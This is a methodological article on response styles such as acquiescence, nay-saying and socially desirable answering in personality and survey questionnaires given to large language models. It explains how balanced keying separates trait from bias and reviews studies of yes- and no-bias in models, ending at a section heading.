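# Acquiescence, extreme responding and reverse-keyed item failures in language model questionnaires

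## What are response styles, and why can they look like self-flattery?

Response styles are tendencies to answer questionnaire items in a certain way regardless of their content, such as agreeing with most statements or keeping to the middle of the scale. Psychologists have studied them in people since the 1940s. They now matter for large language models because researchers give these models personality and value questionnaires written for humans and treat the scores as a description of the model.

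Language models' descriptions of themselves often look flattering. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, three OpenAI models answered the Big Five Inventory, a standard questionnaire on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (proneness to worry and distress). Over 20 runs, GPT-5 averaged 4.69 out of 5 on conscientiousness, against 3.55 in a human comparison sample, and 2.11 on neuroticism, against 3.04. It also scored above the human average on openness and agreeableness, but not on extraversion. The model might be picking whatever answers make it look good, or the scores might describe its behaviour correctly. Part of the scores might also come from how the model uses the answer scale, and that part would change if the same questions were worded the other way round.

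### An item pair and its scoring

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, illustrate how neuroticism is measured with the statements "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". Suppose respondents rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Agreeing with the first indicates more neuroticism, so it is a forward-keyed item, while agreeing with the second indicates less, so it is reverse-keyed.

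The researcher first recodes the reverse-keyed answer by subtracting it from 6, so 5 becomes 1 and 4 becomes 2. A higher number then always means more neuroticism, and the trait score is the average of the answers. An anxious person who answers 4 and 2 has 4 and 4 after recoding and scores 4. A calm person who answers 2 and 4 has 2 and 2 after recoding and scores 2.

An item's keying depends on whether agreeing with it indicates more or less of the trait, not on whether agreeing is flattering. Here the forward-keyed item is unflattering, but on a conscientiousness scale it would usually be flattering, because people prefer low neuroticism and high scores on the other four Big Five traits, as Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*.

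### The styles, and the lean that is not quite one of them

Acquiescence, or yea-saying, is the tendency to agree with statements whatever their content. The survey researcher Jon Krosnick put the size of the effect in people at around 10%, a figure that *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats. Nay-saying is the opposite. The *SENNA Inventory for the Assessment of Social and Emotional Skills*, a test for Brazilian school students, had to allow for both because some students use 4 and 5 far more often than 1 and 2 regardless of the item, and others do the reverse. On a scale that runs from disagreement to agreement, a directional response bias, meaning a constant pull towards one end of the scale, is either acquiescence or nay-saying.

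Extreme responding is a preference for the endpoints of the scale. It affects how far an answer falls from the middle, while the item's content still determines which side it falls on. Midpoint responding is a preference for the middle category. It is unsettled whether these are two ends of one dimension or two separate habits, and *Distinguishing Between Models for Extreme and Midpoint Response Styles* notes that statisticians model them both ways. They could be separate because a respondent who avoids 1 and 5 on a five-point scale doesn't necessarily prefer 3 and may alternate between 2 and 4.

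Misresponse is an answer to a reversed or negated item that contradicts the same respondent's answers to forward-keyed items. For example, a respondent might agree both that they worry and that they keep their cool. This pattern can result from yea-saying or from overlooking a "not". Sometimes the contradiction is only apparent, since many people worry a lot and still stay calm. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas therefore warn, in *Response Styles in Survey Research*, that double agreement may reflect how people interpret reversed items rather than acquiescence.

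The desirable lean is a tendency to choose the answer that makes the respondent look good. Its direction depends on the item's content, so respondents lean towards disagreeing with "I worry about things" and agreeing with "I keep my cool". The psychologist Allen Edwards introduced the idea in 1953, linking how desirable people judge a trait to be with how likely they are to claim it. Later scales test for it with statements such as "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake", which *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) quotes from the Marlowe–Crowne scale.

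On the item pair, clear cases of each tendency would look like this:

| Tendency | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Neuroticism score | Does it depend on content? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | 4 | 4 | 3 | No |
| Nay-saying | 2 | 2 | 3 | No |
| Extreme responding | 1 or 5 | 5 or 1 | 1 or 5 | Only for the choice of endpoint |
| Midpoint responding | 3 | 3 | 3 | No |
| Misresponse | 4 (or 2) | 4 (or 2) | 3 | Varies with the cause |
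| Desirable lean | 1 or 2 | 4 or 5 | 1 to 2 | Yes |

The bottom row is hard to interpret because a truly calm respondent would give the same answers. In the encyclopedia entry *Response Sets*, the psychologist Samuel Messick lists three possible explanations for people's desirable answers: they are trying to make a good impression, they are accurately reporting desirable traits, or they sincerely hold a biased view of themselves. He found neither of the first two fully convincing and leaned towards the third. Statistics that remove yea-saying don't solve this problem. In the framework of Meyer and colleagues, a tendency to give desirable answers counts as part of the trait, not as response bias.

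### From true-false tests to the "response-style myth"

Worry about these habits began with school examinations. In 1942 the educational psychologist Lee Cronbach studied true-false tests, on which students who are unsure tend to mark "true". Messick's entry explains that weak students who guess "true" gain marks on the true statements and lose them on the false ones. The gap between them and the students who know the material is therefore wider on the false statements, which makes those statements a better measure of knowledge.

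Cronbach named the general problem "response set" in 1946. *Procedures for Obtaining Separate Set and Content Components of a Test Score* (Helmstadter, 1956) quotes a definition of it as any tendency that makes a person answer differently than he would if the same content came in a different form. As a result, two people with the same ability or trait can receive different scores. Cronbach's 1950 paper discussed remedies: changing the format (for example, from true-false to multiple choice), rewriting the instructions, or computing a separate score for the response set and correcting for it.

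Cronbach treated response sets mostly as error, but others thought they reflected personality. In 1958, Douglas Jackson and Messick proposed the term "response style" for sets that last over time and appear on more than one test. In 1960, Couch and Keniston published a study of "yeasayers" and "naysayers" in which habitual agreers appeared extraverted, expressive and impulsive. Habitual agreement was a practical problem for scales of authoritarian attitudes, which scored all their items in one direction, so anyone who agreed readily looked authoritarian. *Authoritarianism Scales And Response Bias*, an article in *Psychological Bulletin*, concludes that agreement bias is a major factor on those scales but not on the MMPI, a long clinical questionnaire.

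In his 1965 paper "The great response-style myth", Leonard Rorer rejected the idea that response styles express personality. Critics of balanced scales (scales with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items) drew mainly on his point that different measures of acquiescence hardly correlate with one another. If acquiescence were a trait, people who agree a lot on one questionnaire should agree a lot on the next.

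One reply was that "acquiescence" had been used for more than one tendency. Messick (1966), in *The Psychology of Acquiescence*, distinguished a tendency to agree with items one does not know how to answer from a tendency to accept many different characteristics as true of oneself. Someone with the second tendency might accept both "I am calm" and "I am tense" but reject "I am not calm", so a test built from negated items would miss it.

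Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite later studies in which acquiescence, nay-saying, extreme responding and midpoint responding stayed stable over a year, and another in which acquiescence stayed stable over four years. They think this "might be enough" to counter Rorer, but their review also includes a result that supports him. In 2010, researchers compared two ways of measuring acquiescence and found the same overall amount with each, but the measures correlated poorly, so they didn't identify the same people as yea-sayers. Agreement was moderate to strong for extreme responding. The links between response styles and personality are also uncertain, because psychologists usually measure personality with rating scales, which the styles can distort.

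Rorer's objection still has force against the idea that acquiescence is a general human trait, but much less against the narrower worry that it distorts scores on a particular scale, since a person can agree regardless of content on one questionnaire and nowhere else. *Acquiescent Response Tendency* (2005), an article posted on a blog, argues that results from a scale worded in one direction always allow two readings, and that it is careless not to rule one out by balancing the items. Test designers have largely accepted this for at least some major inventories. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* describes a questionnaire in which every scale has equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, so that a tendency to agree cancels out in the total.

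For language models, the narrower worry that yea-saying has raised a model's score matters most. Researchers can show that this has happened without showing that the model has a yea-saying personality.

### How a yes-sayer comes to look vain

A questionnaire might contain ten items that all describe virtues, such as finishing what one starts, treating people fairly and staying patient under pressure. A respondent who answers 4 to every item, regardless of content, scores 4.0 and seems to have a high opinion of himself. If the ten items described faults instead, such as leaving jobs half done or snapping at people, the same respondent would still answer 4 to everything and would seem to be a harsh self-critic, although nothing about him had changed.

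A nay-sayer gives the opposite impressions, seeming modest when disagreeing with ten virtues and unwilling to admit faults when disagreeing with ten of them. The second case is easy to miss because people associate questionnaire bias with saying yes. On a scale made up of symptoms, worries or bad habits, saying no makes the respondent look better.

Extreme responding can exaggerate an existing lean but doesn't create one. For example, a respondent who thinks mildly well of himself may answer 5 to items describing virtues when he would otherwise answer 4. Midpoint responding shrinks the lean and can even look like self-criticism when compared with human norms. Given the human averages quoted earlier, a model that answers 3 to every conscientiousness item scores 0.55 points below the average person.

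Response styles can also make separate virtues seem related. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas report a consumer survey in which concern for one's health correlated at 0.28 with ethnocentrism, though no obvious theory connects the two. After the analysts controlled for response styles, the correlation fell to 0.02. Similarly, a yes-sayer who fills in questionnaires on honesty, kindness and diligence will seem to have good character all round, and in a group with many yes-sayers the three virtues will appear correlated.

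GPT-5's profile does not fit simple yea-saying very well. A uniform tendency to agree raises the conscientiousness score if most of those items describe diligence, but it lowers the neuroticism score only if most of the neuroticism items describe calm. High scores on the virtues and low scores on the faults fit better with a bias toward socially desirable answers, or with an accurate self-description. The strength of this argument depends on how the questionnaire keys its items.

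### Putting a questionnaire to a model

A person usually fills in a questionnaire in one sitting, from top to bottom, but with a model the researcher has to decide how many items it sees in one session. Meyer and colleagues put each item to the model in a fresh chat, so that earlier questions and answers could not affect later ones, and also ran a comparison in which the preceding items stayed visible. Salecha and colleagues split a 100-item Big Five questionnaire into batches and opened a new session for each batch. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), Salecha said the model was given one question, 20 questions or all 100 at a time. Shown only five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey with over 90% accuracy, and in larger batches the models' answers shifted towards the desirable ends of the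 traits.

Researchers must also decide what counts as an answer. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers can have the model write out a rating, using software to allow only valid ratings if necessary, or they can read the probabilities of "1" to "5" directly. The two methods may give different results for the same model. If a model gives "4" a probability of 40% and "3" a probability of 35% on every item, and always writes the likelier token, its written answers will all be 4s, even though the probabilities show only a mild preference for 4 over 3. Meyer and colleagues tried both methods on models with downloadable weights but used only written answers for ten commercial models. On the downloadable models, they also reversed the order of the answer options, which helps distinguish a tendency to agree from a tendency to choose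 the last option.

Finally, the researcher chooses whose answers to collect. In default self-report, the model answers for itself, with no assigned persona. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, for example, asks the model whether each statement is true or false of itself. In simulation, the model stands in for human respondents. *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?* lists uses of such "silicon samples" in political polling, economics and market research. In *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?*, Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026) compared GPT-generated answers with those of 111 Italian university students. They tested whether the generated answers varied as much as the human ones and whether the traits were related to each other in the same way.

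Only default self-report bears directly on how a model presents itself. If a researcher tells a model to answer as a 50-year-old nurse and it strongly agrees that it keeps its cool, that answer is a prediction of what a nurse would choose. Real nurses may flatter themselves a little on questionnaires, and some tend to agree with items regardless of content, so a faithful simulation should reproduce both habits. A flattering answer can therefore be a correct prediction, even though it would count as distortion in a self-report. If the simulated nurses come out calmer than real ones, this shows a bias in how the model portrays people rather than in how it presents itself.

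Self-report and simulation are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Meyer and colleagues study models in their default state, yet their system message tells the model to act as a respondent without saying which one. Salecha and colleagues used instructions close to those that human participants receive. Many of the items also assume that the respondent has a body and a social life. A model that agrees with "I like to go to parties" can hardly be describing parties it has attended. It may be answering as some unspecified person, so even a default self-report may be partly simulation.

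## What does balanced keying separate?

A model's ratings reflect both the content of the items and how the model uses the answer scale, whether it answers for itself or as an unspecified person. If a questionnaire has both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, a researcher can separate these two influences with simple arithmetic. This method is good at removing acquiescence from a score, but it doesn't remove the tendency to give socially desirable answers.

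### Two averages, two estimates

Meyer and colleagues treat each answer as a sum of four parts:

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

The midpoint m is 3 on a 1-to-5 scale. The respondent's trait level θ is on the same scale, so θ − m is how far the respondent is above or below the midpoint. The keying sign k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The directional bias b is positive for a yea-sayer and negative for a nay-sayer. Noise is the unsystematic variation between answers.

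Only the trait part is multiplied by k. An agreeable respondent therefore gives higher ratings to "I treat people kindly" and lower ratings to "I am often rude to people", while a yea-sayer gives higher ratings to both.

To use this difference, the researcher averages the raw answers, before any recoding, separately for each keying. Let F be the forward average and R the reverse average. With enough items the noise averages out, which leaves:

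F = m + (θ − m) + b = θ + b

R = m − (θ − m) + b = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting R from F removes b and gives F − R = 2θ − 2m. Halving this and adding the midpoint gives the trait level:

trait estimate = m + (F − R)/2

Adding F and R removes θ instead and gives F + R = 2m + 2b. Halving this and subtracting the midpoint gives the bias:

bias estimate = (F + R)/2 − m

For example, a respondent who averages 4.5 on the forward-keyed items and 2.5 on the reverse-keyed ones has a trait estimate of 4 and a bias estimate of 0.5. Under the model, this bias makes every answer half a point too high.

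The same notation shows what happens to an ordinary questionnaire score. Recoding turns the reverse average into 2m − R, which equals θ − b. If a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, the usual score is:

score = (1 − p)(θ + b) + p(θ − b) = θ + (1 − 2p)b

The whole bias goes into the score when no items are reverse-keyed (p = 0), and it cancels out when half are (p = 1/2). Near-balance removes most of it. Meyer and colleagues gave their models the IPIP-NEO-300, a 300-item Big Five questionnaire on which 40% to 60% of each trait's items are reverse-keyed, so at most a fifth of the bias remains in any trait score. Estimating trait and bias separately doesn't require balance, only enough items of each keying for stable averages.

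Balanced keying cancels acquiescence bias in the total score but leaves it in the individual answers. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* had to add a variable for acquiescence to describe the item-level answers adequately, even though every scale in that questionnaire is balanced.

Meyer and colleagues extend the idea to choice tasks. Suppose a respondent chooses between two lotteries, and the risky one is labelled A in some problems and B in others. A respondent who likes risk will switch labels to follow the risky lottery, while one who favours the label B will keep choosing B.

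### The "agree bias" index

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, use an index they call agree bias. On a five-point scale, it is the average of the forward-keyed answers minus the average of the recoded reverse-keyed ones:

agree bias = F − (6 − R) = F + R − 6

On the same scale, the bias estimate is (F + R)/2 − 3, so agree bias is twice as large. A respondent who strongly agrees with everything has F = R = 5, which gives the highest possible agree bias, 4, and the highest possible bias estimate, 2. Agree bias also equals the trait score from forward-keyed items alone minus the trait score from reverse-keyed items alone.

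Sühr and colleagues report values from 0.6 for GPT-4 to 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. These are twice the shift per answer, which is 0.3 and 0.75 points respectively. This factor of two matters when comparing published figures.

Either index can be misleading if a researcher pools traits whose items are keyed differently, so it is safest to calculate it for one trait at a time. For example, if a questionnaire's conscientiousness items are all forward-keyed and its extraversion items are all reverse-keyed, a conscientious introvert would sincerely agree with nearly every item and look like a yea-sayer.

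### Three respondents who all score 4

Suppose three respondents answer the items about kindness and rudeness. The first says yes to everything. The second is only moderately agreeable but picks the answers that make a good impression. The third really is agreeable.

| Respondent | "I treat people kindly" | "I am often rude to people" | Forward-only score | Balanced score | Bias estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
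| Yes-sayer | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Self-flatterer | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Truly agreeable | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

On the forward-keyed item alone, all three score 4 and look equally kind. The reverse-keyed item exposes the yes-sayer, whose score falls to 3.

The self-flatterer and the truly agreeable respondent match in every column. More items of the same sort wouldn't separate them, because a self-flatterer who can always tell which answer sounds kind would still answer like the agreeable respondent after 200 items.

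If the yes-sayer really ignores content, the answers contain no information about agreeableness. The formula still gives a balanced score of 3, which is easy to misread as average agreeableness.

Yea-saying and a lean toward desirable answers can also occur together. A respondent who answers 5 to the kindness item and 3 to the rudeness item has a trait estimate of 4 and a bias estimate of 1. Finding directional bias in a model's answers therefore doesn't rule out that they also lean toward desirable ones.

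### The forward-reverse correlation

The correlation between F and R across many respondents can also show whether they differ mainly in the trait or mainly in the bias. The correlation is negative if they differ mainly in the trait, because those who agree more with the forward-keyed items agree less with the reverse-keyed ones, and positive if they differ mainly in how readily they agree.

The algebra is short. The trait enters F with a plus sign and R with a minus sign, while the bias enters both with a plus sign. Writing V(θ) for the variance of the trait across respondents and V(b) for the variance of the bias, the covariance of the two averages is:

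Cov(F, R) = V(b) − V(θ)

If trait and bias are independent and the noise is negligible, F and R each have variance V(θ) + V(b). Dividing the covariance by this variance gives the correlation:

r = [V(b) − V(θ)] / [V(θ) + V(b)]

Adding 1 to both sides leaves 2V(b) in the numerator on the right, and halving the result gives the share of the variance that comes from bias:

bias share = V(b) / [V(θ) + V(b)] = (1 + r)/2

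A correlation of −0.8 means bias accounts for 10% of the differences between respondents, and a correlation of +0.6 means it accounts for 80%. Meyer and colleagues found negative correlations in people and positive ones across 56 language models.

Noise makes the contrast look smaller than it is because it adds to the variance of each average but not to their covariance. Suppose the trait variance is 0.9, the bias variance is 0.1 and each answer has a noise variance of 1. The true bias share is then 10%. With five items of each keying, the expected correlation between the two averages is −0.67 and the estimated bias share is 17%. With 25 of each, the estimate falls to about 12%. The IPIP-NEO-300 has at least 24 items of each keying per trait, so Meyer and colleagues treat the distortion as negligible there.

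If trait and bias are not independent, for example because agreeable respondents also tend to be yea-sayers, the extra terms cancel in the covariance, so a positive correlation still means that bias varies more than the trait. But the variances of F and R are no longer equal, so (1 + r)/2 no longer gives the exact share.

The test measures only differences between respondents, which seriously limits what it can show about flattery. Suppose 50 models all rate themselves one point too agreeable and differ only in how readily they agree. The correlation would be strongly positive and the bias share close to 100%, although every model flatters itself. Flattery shared equally by all models adds nothing to the variance. It appears in the average trait estimate, which researchers have to examine separately.

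### Where a desirable lean ends up

The model of Meyer and colleagues has no separate term for desirable answering, but adding one is simple. Let s be the strength of a respondent's desirable lean. Let d be +1 for an item where agreeing makes the respondent look good and −1 for an item where disagreeing does. Then:

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + d·s + noise

On a conscientiousness scale, agreeing with a forward-keyed item looks good and agreeing with a reverse-keyed item looks bad, so d equals k. On a neuroticism scale the opposite holds, so d equals −k. Both cases fit d = g·k, where g is +1 for a desirable trait and −1 for an undesirable one. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) also separates the two signs, giving each statement a keying direction and each trait a desirability direction.

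Replacing d with g·k puts the desirable lean inside the same bracket as the trait:

answer = m + k(θ + g·s − m) + b + noise

This is the original equation with θ + g·s in place of θ, so the earlier steps still apply. The trait estimate now equals θ + g·s, and the bias estimate still equals b. A self-flatterer with a true level of 3 and a lean of 1 gets trait estimates of 4 on agreeableness and 2 on neuroticism, with a bias estimate of 0 on both.

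In the correlation test, too, the variance of θ + g·s replaces the trait variance, so if some models lean further toward desirable answers than others, the test counts that difference as a difference in trait. For this reason, Meyer and colleagues argue that social desirability can't explain the directional bias they found. It also means that a large directional bias isn't evidence against a desirable lean.

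The proof depends on the desirable answer changing direction with the keying. Bäckström and Björklund (2020), in *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales*, provide evidence that it mostly does. They asked 50 Swedish students to rate how desirable personality statements were, from 1 (undesirable) through 5 (neutral) to 9 (desirable), with about 29 students rating each statement. The statements included 200 from a Swedish version of the 300-item Big Five inventory. They then reversed the ratings of negatively phrased items and of neuroticism items, so that a high number meant students rated the favourable end of the trait as desirable. The average was 6.55. A balanced set of items would have averaged about 5 if desirability were unrelated to keying.

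An average of 6.55 is well short of 9, and the items varied. Excitement seeking, a narrower trait within extraversion, came out as neutral, so a respondent who wants to look good has little reason to answer those items one way rather than the other.

When the desirable answer flips only partly, the lean divides between the two estimates. Let D(F) be the average desirability of agreeing with the forward-keyed items, from −1 to +1, and D(R) the same for the reverse-keyed items. Then:

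trait estimate = θ + s[D(F) − D(R)]/2

bias estimate = b + s[D(F) + D(R)]/2

If agreement is flattering on the forward-keyed items and equally unflattering on the reverse-keyed ones (values of +1 and −1), a respondent's whole lean toward flattering answers goes into the trait estimate. If the reverse-keyed items are neutral instead, half the lean goes into the trait estimate and half into the bias estimate, so a respondent that only flatters itself looks partly acquiescent. If agreement is equally flattering on both kinds of item, the whole lean goes into the bias estimate. Test designers can therefore keep flattery out of the trait estimate by varying desirability independently of trait direction, though ordinary Big Five questionnaires aren't built this way.

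On an ordinary questionnaire, balanced keying can show whether a model's flattering score comes from yea-saying. If the score falls from 4 on ten statements about virtues to 3 once the researcher adds ten reverse-scored statements about faults, the flattering score came from agreeing with everything. If the score stays at 4, yea-saying is probably not the explanation, but the researcher still can't tell whether the model flatters itself or describes itself correctly.

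Deciding that requires information from outside the questionnaire. Okada and colleagues had it because they assigned models personas with known trait levels and could compare the answers with those targets. Default self-report has no assigned target, so a researcher would need another standard, such as the model's behavior.

### When the two kinds of item are not mirror images

Both estimates assume that a reverse-keyed item measures the same trait as a forward-keyed one, equally well and in the opposite direction. Elek, Cígler and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items*, call this the mirror assumption and argue that it is often inaccurate. Their argument rests on hypotheses from linguistics and logic that they say still need testing, but the arithmetic shows how much it could matter if the assumption fails.

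Suppose forward-keyed items register the trait at full strength and reverse-keyed items at only 60%. A respondent with a trait level of 4.5 and no tendency to say yes would average 4.5 on the forward-keyed items and 2.1 on the reverse-keyed ones. The trait estimate would be 4.2 instead of 4.5, and the bias estimate would be 0.3 instead of 0. GPT-4's agree bias of 0.6 also corresponds to a shift of 0.3.

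Comparing models with people on the same items helps guard against mistaking an effect of the wording for agree bias. Sühr and colleagues had about a million human responses to their questionnaire, and the average agree bias was close to zero, so the wording doesn't make the average person look like a yea-sayer. But the false bias grows with distance from the midpoint, so a model with a more extreme profile than most people could still show some.

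Statisticians can relax the assumption of equal strength with a random-intercept model. In *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores*, Nieto, Garrido and colleagues (2021) describe a version in which each item has its own average and strength, and each respondent has one constant added to every answer. They simulated questionnaires with balanced scales, made 40% of the respondents answer some items inconsistently, and checked how well different models recovered the original scores. With simulated acquiescence, the random-intercept model fitted the answers much better than a model with only the trait, but it recovered the scores no better. Both models' estimates correlated at about 0.95 with the uncontaminated scores, probably because the balanced items had already cancelled most of what the extra constant could correct.

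Yea-saying is a more serious problem for the question of flattery if it is stronger on one kind of item. *Measuring single constructs by single items*, an article on a short personality inventory, lists equal acquiescence on both kinds among the "several improbable assumptions" that complete cancellation would need. Reverse-keyed items often contain a negation, and respondents may agree less readily with negated statements than with plain ones. If a yea-sayer adds 1 point to forward-keyed answers and 0.4 points to reverse-keyed ones, even a perfectly balanced scale leaves half the difference, 0.3 points, in the trait estimate, where it looks just like flattery if the trait is desirable.

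### Bias that is not a constant shift

On a 1-to-5 scale, bias can't always raise an answer by its full amount. A respondent with a trait level of 5 and a bias of 1 would answer 6 to forward-keyed items, but the scale stops at 5. Their answers are 5 to forward-keyed items and 2 to reverse-keyed ones, which give a trait estimate of 4.5 and a bias estimate of 0.5, both too low. The problem is worst for models that answer near the ends of the scale.

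Nieto and colleagues give a starker example with ten items on a four-point scale, where totals run from 10 to 40 and the middle is 25. They replaced half of each respondent's answers with agreement. This raised a low scorer's total from 14 to 24 and lowered a high scorer's from 36 to 26. Strong yea-saying on a balanced scale pulls everyone's total towards the middle, so it would hide part of a model's lean towards flattering answers.

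The replaced answers also raise a more basic doubt about whether yea-saying adds a constant at all. Plieninger and Heck (2018), in *A New Model for Acquiescence*, contrast two accounts. In a shift model, like that of Meyer and colleagues, a yea-sayer moves every answer up by some amount. A move from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" then counts as acquiescence, although the respondent still disagrees. In Plieninger and Heck's mixture model, the respondent agrees with some items regardless of their content and answers the others based on content.

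The same score means different things under the two accounts. Suppose a respondent with a trait level of 4.5 answers 4 automatically on 40% of the items and answers the rest accurately. The forward average is 4.3 and the reverse average is 2.5 before rescoring, which gives a trait estimate of 3.9. Balanced keying reveals the yea-saying, but the trait estimate is 0.6 points too low. At 100% automatic agreement, the score doesn't reflect the trait at all, as with the yes-sayer who scored 3.

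Evidence from people gives some reason to doubt the shift model, which treats yea-saying and nay-saying as opposite ends of one dimension. If that were right, measures of the two should have a strong negative correlation, but Plieninger and Heck cite two studies that found correlations of 0.28 and −0.16. They don't claim to have ruled out the shift model. If the mixture model is closer to the truth for language models, a balanced score understates the desirable lean of any language model that also says yes automatically.

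### Same answer, different causes

Even an accurate bias estimate doesn't identify the cause of the pattern. Some pairs of statements can both be false. In an example from Elek and colleagues, a person of average height can reasonably disagree with both "I am tall" and "I am short". Answers of 2 and 2 give a bias estimate of −1, which is typical of a nay-sayer, although both answers are correct. With "I am not tall" and "I am not short", the same person would agree twice and look like a yea-sayer.

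Missing a reversal can raise the bias estimate, as acquiescence does. In *Reversed Item Bias*, Weijters, Baumgartner and Schillewaert distinguished the two by measuring acquiescence with a separate set of statements on many unrelated subjects. A person who agrees with most of those statements is unlikely to do so because they missed a reversal.

They also describe a confirmation bias that can affect the trait estimate but is neither a trait nor a form of flattery. A person who first reads "I tend to be talkative" recalls talkative moments, which influence their answers to later items about being quiet. The answers are consistent with each other, but the person seems more extraverted than if the item about being quiet had come first. In a model that receives each item in a fresh chat, a similar bias would instead favour whatever each statement claims. It would increase agreement with forward-keyed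 and reverse-keyed items alike, and so look like yea-saying.

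## Do language models lean towards yes or no?

Some language models say yes too often and others say no too often, and the same model can switch from one to the other when the questions or their wording change. Sühr and colleagues found yea-saying on personality statements in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, while a larger test on legal texts found too many "no" answers. The results conflict partly because researchers have measured different things. A model may prefer the word "no", the last option listed, or agreement with whatever a question asserts, and only the third is acquiescence.

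### Early evidence for yes

In 2023, Dentella and colleagues reported that language models have a yes-bias when judging grammar, much like the unsure students who marked "true" in Cronbach's examinations.

Opinion questions have no right answer, so a researcher has to compare responses to two wordings. In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (2024), Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues compared neutral and leading versions of 176 two-option questions from a survey panel run by the Pew Research Center. The neutral version of one question asks whether the United States is more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak. The leading version begins "Wouldn't you agree that", asserts that the country is more united, and offers "Yes" and "No". The researchers collected 50 answers to each version from nine models and checked whether "Yes" was more common than the matching option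 in the neutral version.

It was significantly more common in six models, by 2 to 19 percentage points. It was 12 points less common in Llama 2 13B, and two models showed no significant change.

This looks like mild yea-saying, but changes that don't affect people also moved the models' answers. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the leading wording raised the share by 5.5 points, while scrambling the letters inside words lowered it by 28.7 points. The model may have been reacting to unfamiliar wording rather than to the invitation to agree. The leading questions are also ambiguous, because "yes" and "no" have no settled meaning after "wouldn't you agree".

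### More "no" answers, whatever "no" means

Daniel Braun ran a much larger test in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*. Five models classified legal texts in nine tasks, seven of them in English, one in German and one in Polish. Each of 7,595 questions came in five wordings, which makes about 38,000 variants. For a contract clause, the wordings were:

- **Neutral:** What kind of clause is this, "Valid" or "Void"?
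- **Yes/no:** Is this clause valid?
- **Agreement:** Do you agree that this clause is valid?
- **Negated agreement:** Don't you agree that this clause is valid?
- **Disagreement:** Do you disagree that this clause is valid?

In the yes/no and agreement wordings, "no" means that the clause is void, the second option in the neutral wording. In the disagreement wording, "no" means that it is valid. The English counts below are each out of 3,394 answers:

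| Model | Second option, neutral wording | "No" to yes/no wording | "No" to "Do you agree…?" | "No" to "Do you disagree…?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 479 | 1,391 | 1,115 | 1,390 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 690 | 2,088 | 1,978 | 734 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 409 | 996 | 837 | 1,605 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,626 | 2,131 | 2,105 | 269 |
| GPT-4o | 1,265 | 2,145 | 1,977 | 1,476 |

With the yes/no wording, all five models said "no" more often than they had chosen the second option, by 31% to 203%. When asked whether they disagreed, all except Llama 3.3 70B again said "no" more often than that baseline. A tendency to disagree would have led them to answer "yes" to this question, so Braun concluded that the models favour the word "no" rather than disagreement. German and Polish showed no clear pattern. In German, for example, the yes/no wording raised the "no" count by 220% for Mistral Small and lowered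 it by 24% for GPT-4o.

The counts are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they seem. In the disagreement wording, "no" corresponds to the first option, but Braun compared the number of "no" answers with how often models chose the second option in the neutral wording. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option 2,915 times in the neutral wording, so its 1,390 "no" answers are a fall of more than half. Comparing "no" answers with neutral-wording choices of the first option shows a fall in all five models.

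The agreement and disagreement wordings can also be compared with each other, without the neutral one. A consistent respondent says "yes" to one and "no" to the other, so half of the combined answers should be "no", whatever the texts contain. A preference for the word "no" would push the share above half. The share is 51% for GPT-4o and 35% to 40% for the other four models, which by this measure lean towards the word "yes". All five models denied more often, in both wordings, that the text had the property in question, which is closer to nay-saying than to a preference for a word.

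Even this reading assumes that the neutral wording gives an unbiased baseline, but that wording was sometimes biased too. Asked neutrally whether a clause capped liability, Llama 3.1 8B answered "Cap" 1,241 times out of 1,246, although only half the clauses contained a cap. The yes/no wording reduced this to 456 and raised accuracy from 50% to 80%, so most of the extra "no" answers were corrections. The neutral wording also always listed the same option first, which could have favoured it. All the texts were legal and Braun tried only one prompt per wording, so the results may not carry over to statements about oneself.

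Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, varied the answer labels to control for the effect of the word "No". Their five models simulated survey respondents and judged 210 value statements, such as that abortion should be a legal option. On a scale from 0 to 10, 74.5% of the answers were on the supporting side. Support fell to 60.7% when the labels were "Yes" and "No", to 65.7% when 1 meant support and 0 meant opposition, and to 58.7% when the digits were swapped. Because support also fell with the numeric labels, a preference for the word "No" can't fully explain the drop.

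The same models did seem to favour "No" when they judged news headlines. They rated 39.9% of headlines positive on a scale and 24.6% when the options were the letters K and L. When they were asked whether the headline was negative, so that "No" meant positive, they rated 59.3% positive. But answering "No" also meant rejecting the claim that the headline was negative, so the result could reflect either a preference for the word or a tendency to reject claims.

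People, unlike the models, may say "Yes" more often in a binary format. Lu and colleagues cite a study of Honduran households in which respondents were 13% more likely to say "Yes" in a binary format than on a continuous scale. If so, the models were predicting human answers badly, though this is only indirect evidence about default self-report.

### The direction depends on the model and the questions

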